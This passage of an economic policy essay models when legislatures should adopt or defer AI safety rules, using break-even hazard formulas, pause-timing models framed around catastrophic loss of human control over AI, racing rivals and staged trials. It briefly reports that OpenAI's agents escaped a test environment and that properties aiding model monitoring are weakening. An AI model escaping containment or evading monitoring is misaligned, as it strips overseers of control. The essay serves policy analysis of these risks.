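A fix expected in four years therefore raises the value of h, the yearly chance of disaster, needed to justify the law from 0.026% to 0.076%, or about threefold. That is modest compared with the disagreement about h, where one expert's estimate may be a hundred times another's. The forecast of the fix changes whether someone should support the law only if their estimate lies between those two figures. Someone who thinks h is 1 in 500 should support the law even if the chips are four years away, and someone who thinks it is 1 in 10,000 should oppose it even if the chips never come.

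Doubling both costs doubles the break-even hazard, and doubling the loss halves it. The discount rate matters less. The 2003 edition of Circular A-4, the US government's guide to regulatory analysis, recommended rates of 3% and 7%, and the White House budget office reinstated that edition in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. At 7%, the break-even hazard rises from 0.076% to 0.084% if the fix is four years away, and from 0.026% to 0.034% if it never comes.

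### When the date of the fix does not matter

If the rule has no sunk cost, K is zero and the test becomes

ehL > c

If the rule lapses when the fix comes, the arrival rate drops out of the calculation, so the decision is the same whether the fix is expected next spring or in 2060.

Suppose a basement is flooding and the plumber cannot say when he will arrive. If the owner can rent a pump by the day, and a day's rental costs less than a day's flood damage, she should rent one now and return it when the plumber has finished. His arrival time matters only if she has to buy the pump, because he might arrive an hour after she pays for it.

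An early fix reduces the total harm that a rule can prevent, but it also reduces the rule's total running cost in the same proportion. Only the money spent at the start stays the same, so an expected fix justifies waiting only if some of that money cannot be recovered.

Some of the losses a rule causes each year, such as cancers missed while it holds back a diagnostic tool, are also permanent, but they still belong in c. The country bears these losses in the same year that it gets the rule's protection, so a legislature can compare the two directly. If the losses are larger than the harm the rule prevents, the rule is a bad one no matter when the fix comes.

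Legislators can use this result when an industry asks for a deferral because a fix is close. They can ask how much companies would have to spend up front and could not recover. Most of the cost of a duty to report incidents, or to have outside testers attack a model before launch, is staff time that ends with the duty. An approaching fix is therefore a weak reason to oppose such a duty, though a company may have other, good reasons.

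Costs can also be very low. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023) estimates that the government's preferred approach would have a net cost to business of £29.7 million a year, though that approach was much lighter than a data centre law. But if a rule with no sunk cost and a yearly cost of $40 million could halve the chance of a $10 trillion disaster, it would break even at a hazard of 0.0008%, or 1 in 125,000, a year.

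Most rules fall between the rented pump and the bought one. If companies can recover a share s of the sunk cost when the fix arrives, the test becomes

ehL > c + K(r + a(1 − s))

If the buildings and equipment required by a data centre law would keep 90% of their value, the break-even hazard with a four-year fix falls from 0.076% to 0.031%. The interest on the money, rK, remains even if companies recover the full amount, but the fix does not affect it. Recovering 90% of the cost also reversed the decision in Pindyck's pollution example, but the reason for waiting there was that the country was learning how bad the damage was.

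A rule that outlives its purpose has the opposite effect. Suppose the legislature takes five years to repeal the law after the chips have made it useless. Those years would cost about $4.6 billion, valued at the time the fix arrives. Multiplying this by the arrival rate of 0.25 adds about $1.2 billion to the yearly benefit the rule must provide, which raises the break-even hazard from 0.076% to 0.099%. A clause that ends the duty automatically when the chips pass a stated test would avoid this cost, so supporters of early action have a strong interest in making the rule easy to end.

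The arrival rate must count only fixes that would make the rule pointless, so an announcement or a successful demonstration is not enough. If half of the fixes that companies announce work badly or find no buyers, an announced rate of 0.25 becomes an effective rate of 0.125, and the break-even hazard falls to 0.051%. The test also assumes that the rule does not affect this rate, although a rule may speed or slow the research.

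### A fix that may never come

Let q be the probability at the outset that the fix never comes. If it is achievable, it arrives at rate a. After t years without it, the probability that it never comes is

q ÷ (q + (1 − q)e^(−at))

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718 and not the effectiveness of the rule. This is the same calculation as for the hijack-proof payment design, with time running continuously instead of in whole years.

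Suppose there is a 30% prior probability that the chips will never work, and an expected wait of four years if they can. The test should then use the average arrival rate over both possibilities.

| Years without the fix | Chance that it never comes | Average arrival rate | Break-even hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.175 | 0.061% |
| 4 | 54% | 0.115 | 0.049% |
| 8 | 76% | 0.060 | 0.038% |

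Each time the fix misses its expected date, the rule becomes easier to justify. On these assumptions, the industry would need stronger evidence for a second extension than for the first, and stronger still for a third. In practice, the industry often makes much the same argument the second time, describing the same fix as a little closer.

The same calculation gives a length for the wait. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the average arrival rate falls to

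(ehL − c) ÷ K − r

If the hazard is 0.05% a year, the rule prevents $2.5 billion of expected harm a year, and the critical rate is 0.12. The average rate starts at 0.175 and falls to 0.12 after 3.7 years. The legislature should therefore wait up to 3.7 years for the chips and adopt the law then if they have not arrived.

| Yearly hazard | Longest wait that the fix justifies |
|---|---|
| 0.061% or more | None |
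| 0.05% | 3.7 years |
| 0.04% | 7.2 years |
| 0.03% | 13 years |
| 0.026% or less | No limit, because the rule costs too much even if the fix never comes |

When the fix is in doubt, adopting the rule now can also be better than never adopting it but worse than waiting. Without that doubt, the two comparisons gave the same answer. At a hazard of 0.05%, adopting the law today is worth $8.75 billion more than never adopting it, while waiting up to 3.7 years and then adopting it if necessary is worth about $9.6 billion more. The difference, a little over $0.8 billion, is the option value of waiting.

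That gain is small compared with what the country would lose if the deferral became permanent. The legislature should adopt the law today if the chance that it will fail to do so when the wait ends is more than about 9%. Supporters of a deferral who are right about the chips, the costs and the hazard can still reach the wrong decision if they overestimate the chance that a future legislature will act.

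Economists often model research this way. Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, analysed a game in which a risky project might pay off after a random wait, and found that the players experiment too little because each can learn from the others' efforts. The economist Miaomiao Dong explains that players lose confidence in the project as time passes without a breakthrough, which makes them more inclined to leave the work to others. If AI companies behave like this, the arrival rate will drop after a run of failures even if the fix is achievable, and the break-even hazard will fall faster than the table shows.

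But a missed date does not always make a fix less likely to arrive in the next year. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes someone looking for a letter that has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers. Initially, each drawer has a 10% chance of holding it. After four empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen to 67%, but the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen to 17%. After seven, both are 33%.

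The search for a fix could resemble the desk if researchers had a short, complete list of designs and were testing them in turn. A failure would then be a reason to wait for the next test, at least until the list ran out. An industry that wants to use this argument should be able to produce the list, dated before the first failure. Research on prompt injection has had no such list, because people keep inventing new defences and nobody knows how many remain to be tried.

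A third possibility is that the fix depends on how favourable conditions become rather than on how much time passes. *Investment Timing and Technological Breakthroughs* studies a firm that can invest irreversibly in an existing technology or wait for a breakthrough, which happens when market conditions pass some unknown level. The firm should invest in the existing technology only after conditions have fallen far enough below their peak, because no breakthrough can come until they exceed that peak. If alignment or security research depends on funding in the same way, a large budget cut is a reason to stop waiting, even if the promised date is still years off.

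### When nobody agrees on the hazard

All of these results require a value for h, but a disaster that has never happened has no past cases from which to estimate it. The usual remedy is break-even analysis, which starts from the costs and calculates how large the benefits would have to be to justify them. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) gives the example of a project with $60 million of benefits and $55 million of costs that would also kill a thousand sea otters. The project is worth doing only if an otter is worth less than $5,000, so people can decide whether to go ahead without knowing an otter's exact value.

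Regulators already make decisions of this kind. Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, discusses an American rule requiring rear-view cameras in new cars. The Department of Transportation expected the rule to cost at least $546 million and could put a value on only $265 million to $396 million of benefits. It went ahead because of benefits it could not price, such as sparing parents the anguish of running over their own child. Sunstein put the shortfall at at least $200 million, so officials had to judge whether the unpriced benefits were worth that much.

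Sunstein, who headed the White House's regulatory review office from 2009 to 2012, suggests three ways to keep break-even analysis from becoming guesswork. Officials can look for upper or lower bounds on the unknown number. They can compare it with values already assigned in other cases. If neither is possible, they can state the conditions under which the rule would be worth its cost, which Sunstein calls a "conditional justification".

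Supporters of the data centre law could argue that it is worth adopting now if the yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster from stolen weights is at least 1 in 1,300, assuming that the law would halve that chance and that the chips are about four years away. Opponents can then dispute a particular number. If they think the chance is 1 in 5,000, they should say why. If they accept 1 in 1,000 but still want to wait, they must believe that the law would work less well or cost more, or that the chips will arrive sooner.

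A legislature can also calculate how soon the fix must arrive to justify waiting. If it assumes a hazard of 0.05% and is certain that the chips will eventually work, waiting is better only if they are less than about eight years away. If the industry then expects the chips in three years and a regulator expects them in five, their disagreement doesn't affect the decision. The legislature should spend its time on disagreements that do, such as whether the chips will take three years or fifteen.

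When experts give a range for h that spans the threshold, the legislature needs an average, and the type of average can change the result. Suppose three advisers put the yearly hazard at 0.01%, 0.04% and 0.3%, and the legislature trusts them equally. The median is 0.04%, which is below the threshold of 0.076% for a four-year fix, but the mean is 0.117%, which is above it. The mean is the right figure for this test because expected harm rises in direct proportion to the hazard, and the median ignores how much greater the harm would be if the third adviser is right.

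The mean also depends heavily on the third adviser's estimate. Without it, the mean would be 0.025%, and the law would fail the test even if no fix ever came. The legislature should therefore publish the result with and without that estimate, and examine the reasons for it more closely than those for the others. The estimates may also refer to different years. The test holds h constant, whereas *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models how to pace AI, makes the hazard depend on how much safety knowledge has accumulated as AI advances.

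### Losses as large as extinction

The $10 trillion loss in the example is a disaster that a country would survive. Economists value small reductions in the risk of death by what people will pay for them. Sunstein gives $90 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk, which implies $9 million per death avoided. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, uses a value that implies $10 million. At $10 million per death, $10 trillion corresponds to a million deaths.

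If the disaster killed everyone in the United States, about 340 million people, the loss would be $3.4 quadrillion by the same arithmetic. The data centre law would then break even at a yearly hazard of 0.0002%, or about 1 in 450,000, even with the fix four years away. Published estimates are far higher. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% existential risk from AI over a century, and a survey of machine learning researchers whose median answer was 5%. Spread evenly over a hundred years, these are about 0.1% and 0.05% a year. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that the AI estimates are speculative, but say it is often enough for a risk to exceed "some low value".

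This makes the test too easy to pass. Using Ord's figure, the law would be worth adopting if it removed about a tenth of one percent of the total risk, and nobody can measure an effect that small. The law might also increase the risk by that much, perhaps by concentrating the most capable models in a few companies, and the same arithmetic would then give an overwhelming case against it. When L is enormous, the sign of e matters more than anything else in the formula, and it is often the part with the least evidence.

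Multiplying by the number of lives also applies the $10 million figure to much larger risks than those it was based on. People who would pay $90 to avoid a tiny risk could not pay $10 million to avoid certain death. Even avoiding a 1% risk would be valued at $100,000 a person, more than a year's output per head. Jones uses a fuller economic model and still finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is worthwhile in most of the scenarios considered, without counting future generations. For the United States that would be roughly $300 billion a year, so a law costing $10 billion and then $1 billion a year is easily affordable. But this law may not be a good way to spend the money, and a legislature with several such proposals should compare how much risk each removes per dollar.

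Counting the value of all future generations makes the difficulty worse. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments doing this would have to impose extreme burdens on people alive today for minuscule reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. The two would instead count only the present generation's interests, which they think already justify much more spending than governments do now.

Some people would rather not use expected values when the stakes are this high. Gibson and Tang (2025), in *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, observe that standard cost-benefit analysis does not readily fit AI rules when near-existential harm is possible. They consider break-even analysis among other methods and conclude that policymakers should err on the side of caution, while keeping the ability to delay, expand, revise or abandon a rule as evidence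 comes in. Caution is harder to apply when the rule itself might increase the danger, so policymakers still need evidence about e.

It helps to run the test first with a loss that the country would survive. If the data centre law passes the test with a $10 trillion disaster as the loss, its supporters don't need to persuade anyone about extinction. If it passes only when they include extinction, they should have to explain, step by step, how secure buildings would prevent it. Opponents who expect the chips to prevent it instead should have to explain how in the same detail.

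## Calculating the wait when danger grows with capability

The data centre test kept the yearly chance of disaster constant and assumed that a single invention would end it. With AI, each new system may be more dangerous than the last, and safety research may reduce the danger gradually without ever removing it. The economist Li Gan models this situation in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. One rule in the model is a pause, during which a lab may not develop stronger AI systems but can continue its safety research. If a legislature defers the pause, development continues in the meantime, so we can use the model to calculate the resulting loss.

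### Two kinds of hazard

The model covers the period from when AI fully automates software engineering to when it beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. In the model, "catastrophe" means an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

At full speed, a lab uses 45% of its computing power to serve customers, 50% to develop stronger models and 5% for safety research. Its computing power doubles every six months, and better models make research faster, so progress accelerates. The whole process takes 18 months, but the lab makes half of its progress in the last three.

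State hazard is the danger of operating a model of a given capability. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Step hazard depends on how far the lab advances, not how quickly, so slowing down doesn't reduce it. A pause stops step hazard, but state hazard continues for as long as the existing model is in use.

Safety knowledge lowers both. The hazard in any month is

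(state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S)

where e is 2.718 and S is the lab's stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard of the current model and of every later one. The monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A probability of 75% corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386.

The main inputs are judgments, not estimates from data. They come from *How to pace the US frontier*, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in August 2026 after "the better part of a week" of brainstorming. For the sake of example, the group supposed that the journey takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of an AI takeover, and that the chance would fall to about 40% if outside assessors capped each company's risk. Gan treats that cap as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates that, for the pause to reduce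 the chance from 75% to 40%, a month of safety research at the usual level must remove 8.3% of all later hazard. This figure, the most important in the model, therefore depends on one illustrative guess and on the decision to represent a risk cap as a pause.

### What a month's pause is worth

Suppose the lab pauses for a month and then continues exactly as it would have done. Research during the month adds an amount m to its safety knowledge, which lowers every later hazard by a fraction of about m. If the hazard still ahead adds up to A, the research saves mA. But the existing model stays in use for an extra month, which adds a hazard of w. The value of the month is therefore

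mA − w

At the start, m is 0.086 and A is 1.386, while w is only 0.002 because the first model is not very dangerous. Pausing for a month reduces the cumulative hazard by 0.117, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%.

The value of a pause falls as development continues, because the current model becomes more dangerous to keep running and less future hazard remains for research to reduce. By month 15.9, a month of research reduces the hazard by about 0.08, and running the current model for that month adds about the same amount. From then on, the value is negative because a pause makes a catastrophe more likely.

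A lab can do better by moving the computing power it used for developing models to safety research. Safety research then has 11 times as much computing power but, because of diminishing returns, the lab learns only 2.16 times as fast. A month at the start saves 0.255, and the value of a further month stays positive until month 16.7.

More productive safety research means a larger m, which makes a month's pause more valuable. This weakens the case for deferring a rule because safety research is expected to go well. That case works only if research is so productive that it would remove most of the danger even with development at full speed, leaving little hazard for a pause to reduce.

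The formula leaves out the cost of pausing. With the $10 trillion loss from the data centre example, cutting the risk from 75% to 72% is worth about $300 billion. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers go as low as 5%. If that were the full-speed risk and safety research were just as productive, a month's pause would lower it to 4.6%, which is worth about $40 billion. The date when pausing stops helping would not change.

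### Early and late pauses

Longer pauses bring diminishing gains, because the first months of research leave less hazard for later months to reduce. A pause of d months saves

(mA − w) × (1 − e^(−md)) ÷ m

The paper reports that a 12-month pause at the start cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15% if research computing power is moved to safety. The rest of this table comes from applying the paper's formulas to other dates.

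| Start of the 12-month pause | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Month 0 | 15% |
| Month 6 | 19% |
| Month 12 | 31% |
| Month 15 | 50% |
| Month 17 | 81% |
| No pause | 75% |

Deferring the pause by six months loses four percentage points, and deferring it by another six loses twelve more. A short deferral near the start therefore loses fairly little. But the legislature would have to know which month it was in, and progress looks slow for most of the way. At month 12, AI has covered less than a third of the distance, yet by month 17 it is too late for the pause to help.

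There are two reasons why a later pause might be better. Stronger models could make safety research more productive, and knowledge gained from early models might not apply to later ones. Gan tests these separately and together:

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk with the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
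| Same as at the start | All | Month 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | Month 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | Month 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | Month 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Starting later is clearly better only when both are true, and then by about three points. The gain is small partly because safety research becomes more productive only as AI advances, and AI advances slowly at first. By month 9.2, AI has covered only 18% of the distance, so safety research is only about 22% more productive than at the start. A lab that waited for the full threefold improvement would have to run nearly all the risk first. If AI takes 36 months to cover the distance instead of 18, the best start in the last case moves to month 26 and the gain roughly doubles.

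### The productivity bound

People who propose slowing AI often promise both to keep the monthly hazard below a stated level and to limit the delay so that a rival doesn't take the lead. Whether a regulator can do both depends on how fast safety research reduces the hazard, which nobody has measured.

In the example, the ceiling is a hazard of 0.049 a month, or about a 4.8% monthly chance of catastrophe, and no stage of development may arrive more than 12 months late. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve it 5.84 times. At the fitted productivity, and with all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.94 months, so the research takes about 17.2 months in total. The lab has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 of permitted delay.

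If the productivity of safety research were only 0.57 times the fitted value, the halvings would take all 30 months and leave no computing power for development. Below that level, no policy can meet both limits. Gan defines the productivity bound as the lowest productivity that a regulator cannot rule out. A regulator whose bound is half the fitted value therefore should not promise to meet both limits.

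One plan is certain to work in the model if the bound is at least 0.69. The lab spends 12 months only on safety research, then follows its original path a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so the development work that once took half of it takes an eighth, and the rest goes to safety. At a productivity of 0.69, this leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, but customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If the bound is between 0.57 and 0.69, it is unclear whether any policy would work.

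Better evidence would reduce the loss that comes with the promises. If the regulator could rule out productivity below the fitted value, 7.5 months of safety research at the start would be enough, and the five-year loss would fall to 4.1%. The improvements in sandbox tests don't provide this evidence, because they measure how often a particular model misbehaves rather than how much a month of research reduces the chance of losing control of later models.

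### Pausing just before deployment

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a pause is most valuable at the end of development. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, because about 170,000 people die every day and a superintelligence might cure disease and ageing. He considers only the interests of people alive today.

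In its simplest version, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years after a successful launch. A failed launch kills everyone. If the chance of failure is p today and safety work lowers it at a continuous rate of g a year, the best wait in years is

ln[p(0.025 + g) ÷ 0.0243] ÷ g

Here 0.025 is today's yearly death rate and 0.0243 is how much that rate would fall after a success. If the number in square brackets is below 1, the best choice is to launch at once. The formula gives these waits:

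| Yearly fall in the risk of failure | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if it starts at 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 7.9 years |
| 5% | None | 16.7 years |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 9.1 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.5 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.9 years |

A long wait can be justified only if the initial risk is high and progress is slow, because fast progress would finish the work soon. But if progress is very slow, people die waiting for little improvement. The fitted productivity in Gan's model reduces risk by 64% each year. With a starting risk of 75%, that gives a wait of 3.4 years, so Bostrom's method does not always support haste.

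Bostrom then lets the rate of safety progress change over time. Once a finished system exists, researchers can test it directly instead of guessing from weaker ones, and they can use it to help with their research. Safety would improve very quickly for some weeks or months, fairly quickly for about another year, and then more slowly. The best pause in this version usually lasts between a few months and a few years, and comes after the system exists but before wide deployment. In some scenarios, it is worth speeding up the earlier stages to finish the system sooner.

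Gan's model differs from Bostrom's mainly on whether a lab can safely keep a finished system while studying it. In Bostrom's model the AI catastrophe happens at launch, so the main harm from waiting is that people keep dying of other causes, at 2.5% a year. In Gan's model a powerful system is dangerous whenever it is running. Near the end of development its state hazard is 0.6 a month, or a 45% chance of catastrophe in a single month. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment, which is a reason to doubt that labs can hold such a system securely. Labs could reduce the danger by switching the system off for most of the pause, but they would then learn less from it.

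Bostrom also warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have done more good. Gan's model can't capture this risk because the lab in it always obeys.

In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and says the paper leaves out the perspective of minimising existential risk. Including future generations could justify much longer waits, since they would lose everything to extinction and little to a delay of some years. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly an argument for rushing and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. But someone who fully accepts Bostrom's reasoning would still want a pause before deployment, so the reasoning supports deferring the pause but not deferring the law that would allow a government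 to order one.

### Rivals

The one-year limit on delay represents the time a rival country would need to catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American labs stopped. Much of China's progress comes from imitating American models and using American methods, so its progress would also slow.

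Gan (2026) adds the rival to the model in *Agreements Have a Clock*. In this version, a follower six months behind initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries, and the benefit shrinks as the follower catches up. Gan chose the settings to reproduce the one-year estimate, so the 81% is not independent evidence for it.

The type of rule matters when a rival is still racing. In this model, a monthly risk ceiling makes the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe but raises the worldwide risk. The ceiling slows the leader mainly near the end, when the follower can catch up and both countries have very capable systems. Requiring labs to devote fixed shares of their computing power to customers and safety spreads the delay more evenly. This gives a country that can delay for only a year another reason not to save the whole delay for the end.

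Weak security reduces the value of staying ahead. If China can steal the weights of the best American model, racing to build it gives both countries the same capability at almost the same time. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing development while improving security could even leave the United States with a larger lead.

An agreement to pause together would relax the limit only temporarily. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the less time a country that cheats would need to reach the frozen frontier. In Gan's example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.7 after two years. From month 18.9 onwards, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to month 31.8.

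Companies in the same country face a similar problem. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too, and Amodei agreed. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses two companies that each choose when to stop development. A disaster would end both companies' profits. Suppose another month of development would raise a company's profits by 3% if its rival stood still. The company will continue as long as the month's chance of disaster is below 3%, even though part of its gain comes at the rival's expense.

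If each company can see immediately when the other stops, the race ends by the time the risk reaches that level. If they find out only after a delay, both may keep going until a disaster happens, because neither can count on the other to respond in time. The same can happen if they doubt each other's rationality. A binding rule would let each company know that its domestic competitors have stopped, which a voluntary promise may not. While the legislature defers the rule, the companies continue to race.

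### Changing the assumptions

Gan also runs the model with other assumptions about safety research. This table shows how many percentage points each of three rules takes off the 75% risk, and a minus sign means the risk rises. Each rule delays development by up to a year. The pause lowers the risk by slightly less than the 60 points above because the lab returns to full development effort afterwards.

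| Assumption | Pause with extra safety research | Monthly risk ceiling | Using only older models for AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 54.8 | 10.5 | 6.8 |
| Safety research is a quarter as productive | 20.8 | −24.5 | −12.1 |
| Half of early knowledge still applies at the end | 41.9 | −1.9 | −0.1 |
| A fifth of safety computing power also advances capability | 48.7 | −23.9 | 6.8 |
| State hazard continues after the last stage | 55.5 | 52.3 | 29.8 |

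A ceiling can raise the total risk even though the monthly hazard stays low, because a lab that learns slowly has to operate dangerous models for more months.

The fourth row concerns compliance. The main example assumes that labs obey and that safety research does not advance capability. The AI Futures Project expects that regulators would struggle greatly to distinguish safety research from capability research. It would instead require companies to publish the results of their safety research and most of the code, so that any company that used the allowance to advance capability would be helping its competitors.

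All the versions assume that computing power grows at the same rate whatever the rule says. If investors bought fewer chips during a pause, the lab would need a larger share of its computing power to return to its original path. Because computing power keeps growing, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if safety research achieves nothing. The lab resumes with more computing power and so spends less time in the dangerous stages. If the pause starts after month 12.8, this benefit is too small and the risk rises. The result also assumes that step hazard is no worse when a lab moves quickly. Bostrom and the AI Futures Project both worry that computing power left unused during a pause could cause a sudden and dangerous advance afterwards.

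Some of the knowledge gained early may also become obsolete, since AISI found that many of the properties that help people monitor models are weakening. If half of it is lost by the end, an early pause still helps a great deal, but the plan to learn first and catch up later requires productivity of 1.07 times the fitted value instead of 0.69.

The main example leaves out any danger after AI surpasses human experts, on the theory that such an AI, if still under control, can help make its successors safe. If the danger continues, rules that slow the last stages do much better, because what is learned during those stages protects everyone afterwards. This result is closer to Bostrom's view, though the pause still removes slightly more risk than the ceiling and nearly twice as much as using only older models.

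Across the ten versions of safety research that Gan tried, the pause lowered the risk by 21 to 68 percentage points, but all ten start from a 75% risk. A legislator who thinks the risk is nearer 5% should expect a reduction of at most a few points, and has to decide whether that is worth delaying the benefits of AI by up to a year.

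## Checking what the waiting time will teach

The country in Pindyck's pollution example could reasonably wait because it was certain to know after ten years how much damage each ton of pollution did. A legislature that defers an AI safety rule may find out that the danger was exaggerated or that the expected fix works, but it may also learn nothing, in which case the delay has no option value.

Economists who study AI regulation disagree about where the information comes from. Some assume learning by time, in which knowledge grows over the years even if nobody uses the technology, for example through laboratory tests. Others assume learning by use, in which people discover harms only by using the technology, so restricting its use also slows learning.

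Their papers are easy to misread in a debate about deferral, because they are mostly about how fast society should adopt a technology, not when it should pass a rule. Delaying a rule usually has the opposite effect from delaying adoption. Companies keep releasing products while a legislature puts off a safety rule, and some products come out later if it passes one. A paper that recommends delaying adoption until the risks are clearer therefore usually supports an early rule, and a paper that recommends faster adoption usually supports a later one.

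### Learning by time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy in which every industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. There is some chance, μ, that the new technology will lead to a disaster, after which it does damage in every industry that uses it, and some of those industries can't switch back. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a rate of λ a year. Each quiet year therefore makes a disaster look a little less likely:

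dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

The left side is the speed at which the belief changes. The belief falls faster if a disaster would have happened sooner (a larger λ) and if people are more unsure (μ close to 50%). In the paper's numerical example, μ starts at 20% and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average. One year without a disaster lowers μ only to 19.2%, and twenty such years lower it to 8.4%.

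With the settings of that example, an industry should switch to the new technology when

N − O > μλη × [O ÷ (r − g) + (δ − 1)N ÷ (r − G)]

Here N and O are the industry's yearly output with the new and old technologies, G and g are the growth rates of those outputs, and r is the discount rate. The chance that the industry can't switch back is η, and δ is the damage after a disaster as a multiple of the new output. The left side is what the industry gains this year by switching. The right side is the yearly chance of being stuck in a disaster, multiplied by the resulting loss, which is the old output the industry can no longer produce plus the damage in excess of the new output. As years without a disaster lower μ and the new technology's output grows relative to the old one's, more industries pass the test, starting with those where the damage would be smallest.

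Faster technical progress can make this test harder to pass. In one example, an industry's new technology already produces 10% more than the old one, and a disaster would do damage worth twice the output. The discount rate is 4%, the old technology grows by 2% a year, and η is 50%. The industry should switch once the chance of a disaster is below 3.1% if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, but only once it is below 0.7% if the technology grows by 3.8%. The threshold falls because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, while a short delay gives up only a small share of benefits that will keep growing for a long time. Across the whole economy in the example, adoption takes about 40 years at the lower growth rate and almost 60 at the higher one.

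Those lengths shouldn't be taken literally, because growth of 3.8% nearly cancels a discount rate of 4%. Damage a century from now therefore counts about 80% as much as damage today and dominates the sum. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that the effect reverses in industries where the damage would be smaller than the output, so adoption there should be faster when progress is faster.

The model supports a legislature adopting a rule early and loosening it later. One policy in the paper bans the new technology for a fixed period in the industries where it could do the most harm and allows it in the others. If companies bear only part of the damage they cause, some ban of this kind is always better than no regulation. Without a rule, companies adopt the technology wherever their own losses would be small, even though the losses to everyone else may be large there.

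### Learning by use

Joshua Gans (not Li Gan, who modelled a pause) starts from the opposite assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). In his two-period model, if the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of possible users who adopt it, so nobody learns about the harm unless someone uses the technology.

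Suppose that users can switch back. If full use brings a yearly benefit of b, and a harmful technology does damage of d, someone who expected to learn nothing would adopt it only if the chance of harm were below b ÷ d. With learning by use, full adoption is worthwhile as long as the chance of harm is below

(1 + D)b ÷ (d + Db)

where D is the weight given to the second period. (The 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its own payoffs give a plus.) This limit is always higher than b ÷ d, because an expected loss in the first period buys knowledge for the second. Someone who is moderately pessimistic about AI should therefore want people to start using it sooner.

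If users can't switch back, the advice depends on what people believed beforehand. Those who would have adopted the technology anyway should become more careful, since good news might come before they commit fully. Those who would have refused it may have a reason to try it on a small scale.

Not every product has to be in use before its harms show up. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well when conditions outside the laboratory resemble those inside, as with drugs or building materials, and less well when people change their behaviour in response to the product. A test can show that a chatbot writes a good essay, but not what happens to students' motivation once the whole class has a chatbot.

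The model supports deferring a rule that would keep a product off the market if the product's harms would appear in use and users could then stop using it. It offers little support for deferring a rule about publishing model weights, because nobody can recall the copies. Even for ordinary products, Gans's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024) proposes small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage, rather than a pause or the release of everything at once.

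### Limited trials

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has said that the only way to deal properly with AI's risks is to "ship product and learn". Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, quote this remark, but their model shows that learning from use does not require a full release. A developer can give the product to a limited group first, and the chance of learning something useful is

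(users in the trial ÷ users needed for certainty)^α

where α is less than 1. If 1,000 users would be certain to reveal a problem and α is 0.5, a trial with 250 users has a 50% chance of revealing it. The early users teach the most, while the harm they suffer grows only in proportion to their number.

The best policy in the model has two stages. A regulator who is worried enough first caps the number of users in a trial, then uses the results to decide whether to approve a full release or order a withdrawal. Making developers pay for the harm they cause would work equally well if they agreed with the regulator about the risk. But a developer who thinks the product is safe expects to pay very little, and will release it too widely.

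Guerreiro and colleagues point to a real example of a limited trial. In April 2026 Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model to a restricted group, in a programme called Project Glasswing, before releasing it more widely. Anthropic chose to do this, and another company could have chosen differently. If a legislature wants to rely on trials, someone needs the legal power to limit them and to refuse approval afterwards. Deferring the whole law means doing without that power while the first products come out.

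The model also covers the case where nobody can reverse the first release. The regulator should then approve a product only if its expected benefits exceed its expected harm, because people can't act on what they learn later. But this assumes that everyone gets the product at once. If a trial comes first and is irreversible only for its participants, it can still protect everyone else.

### An AI agent for hospital records

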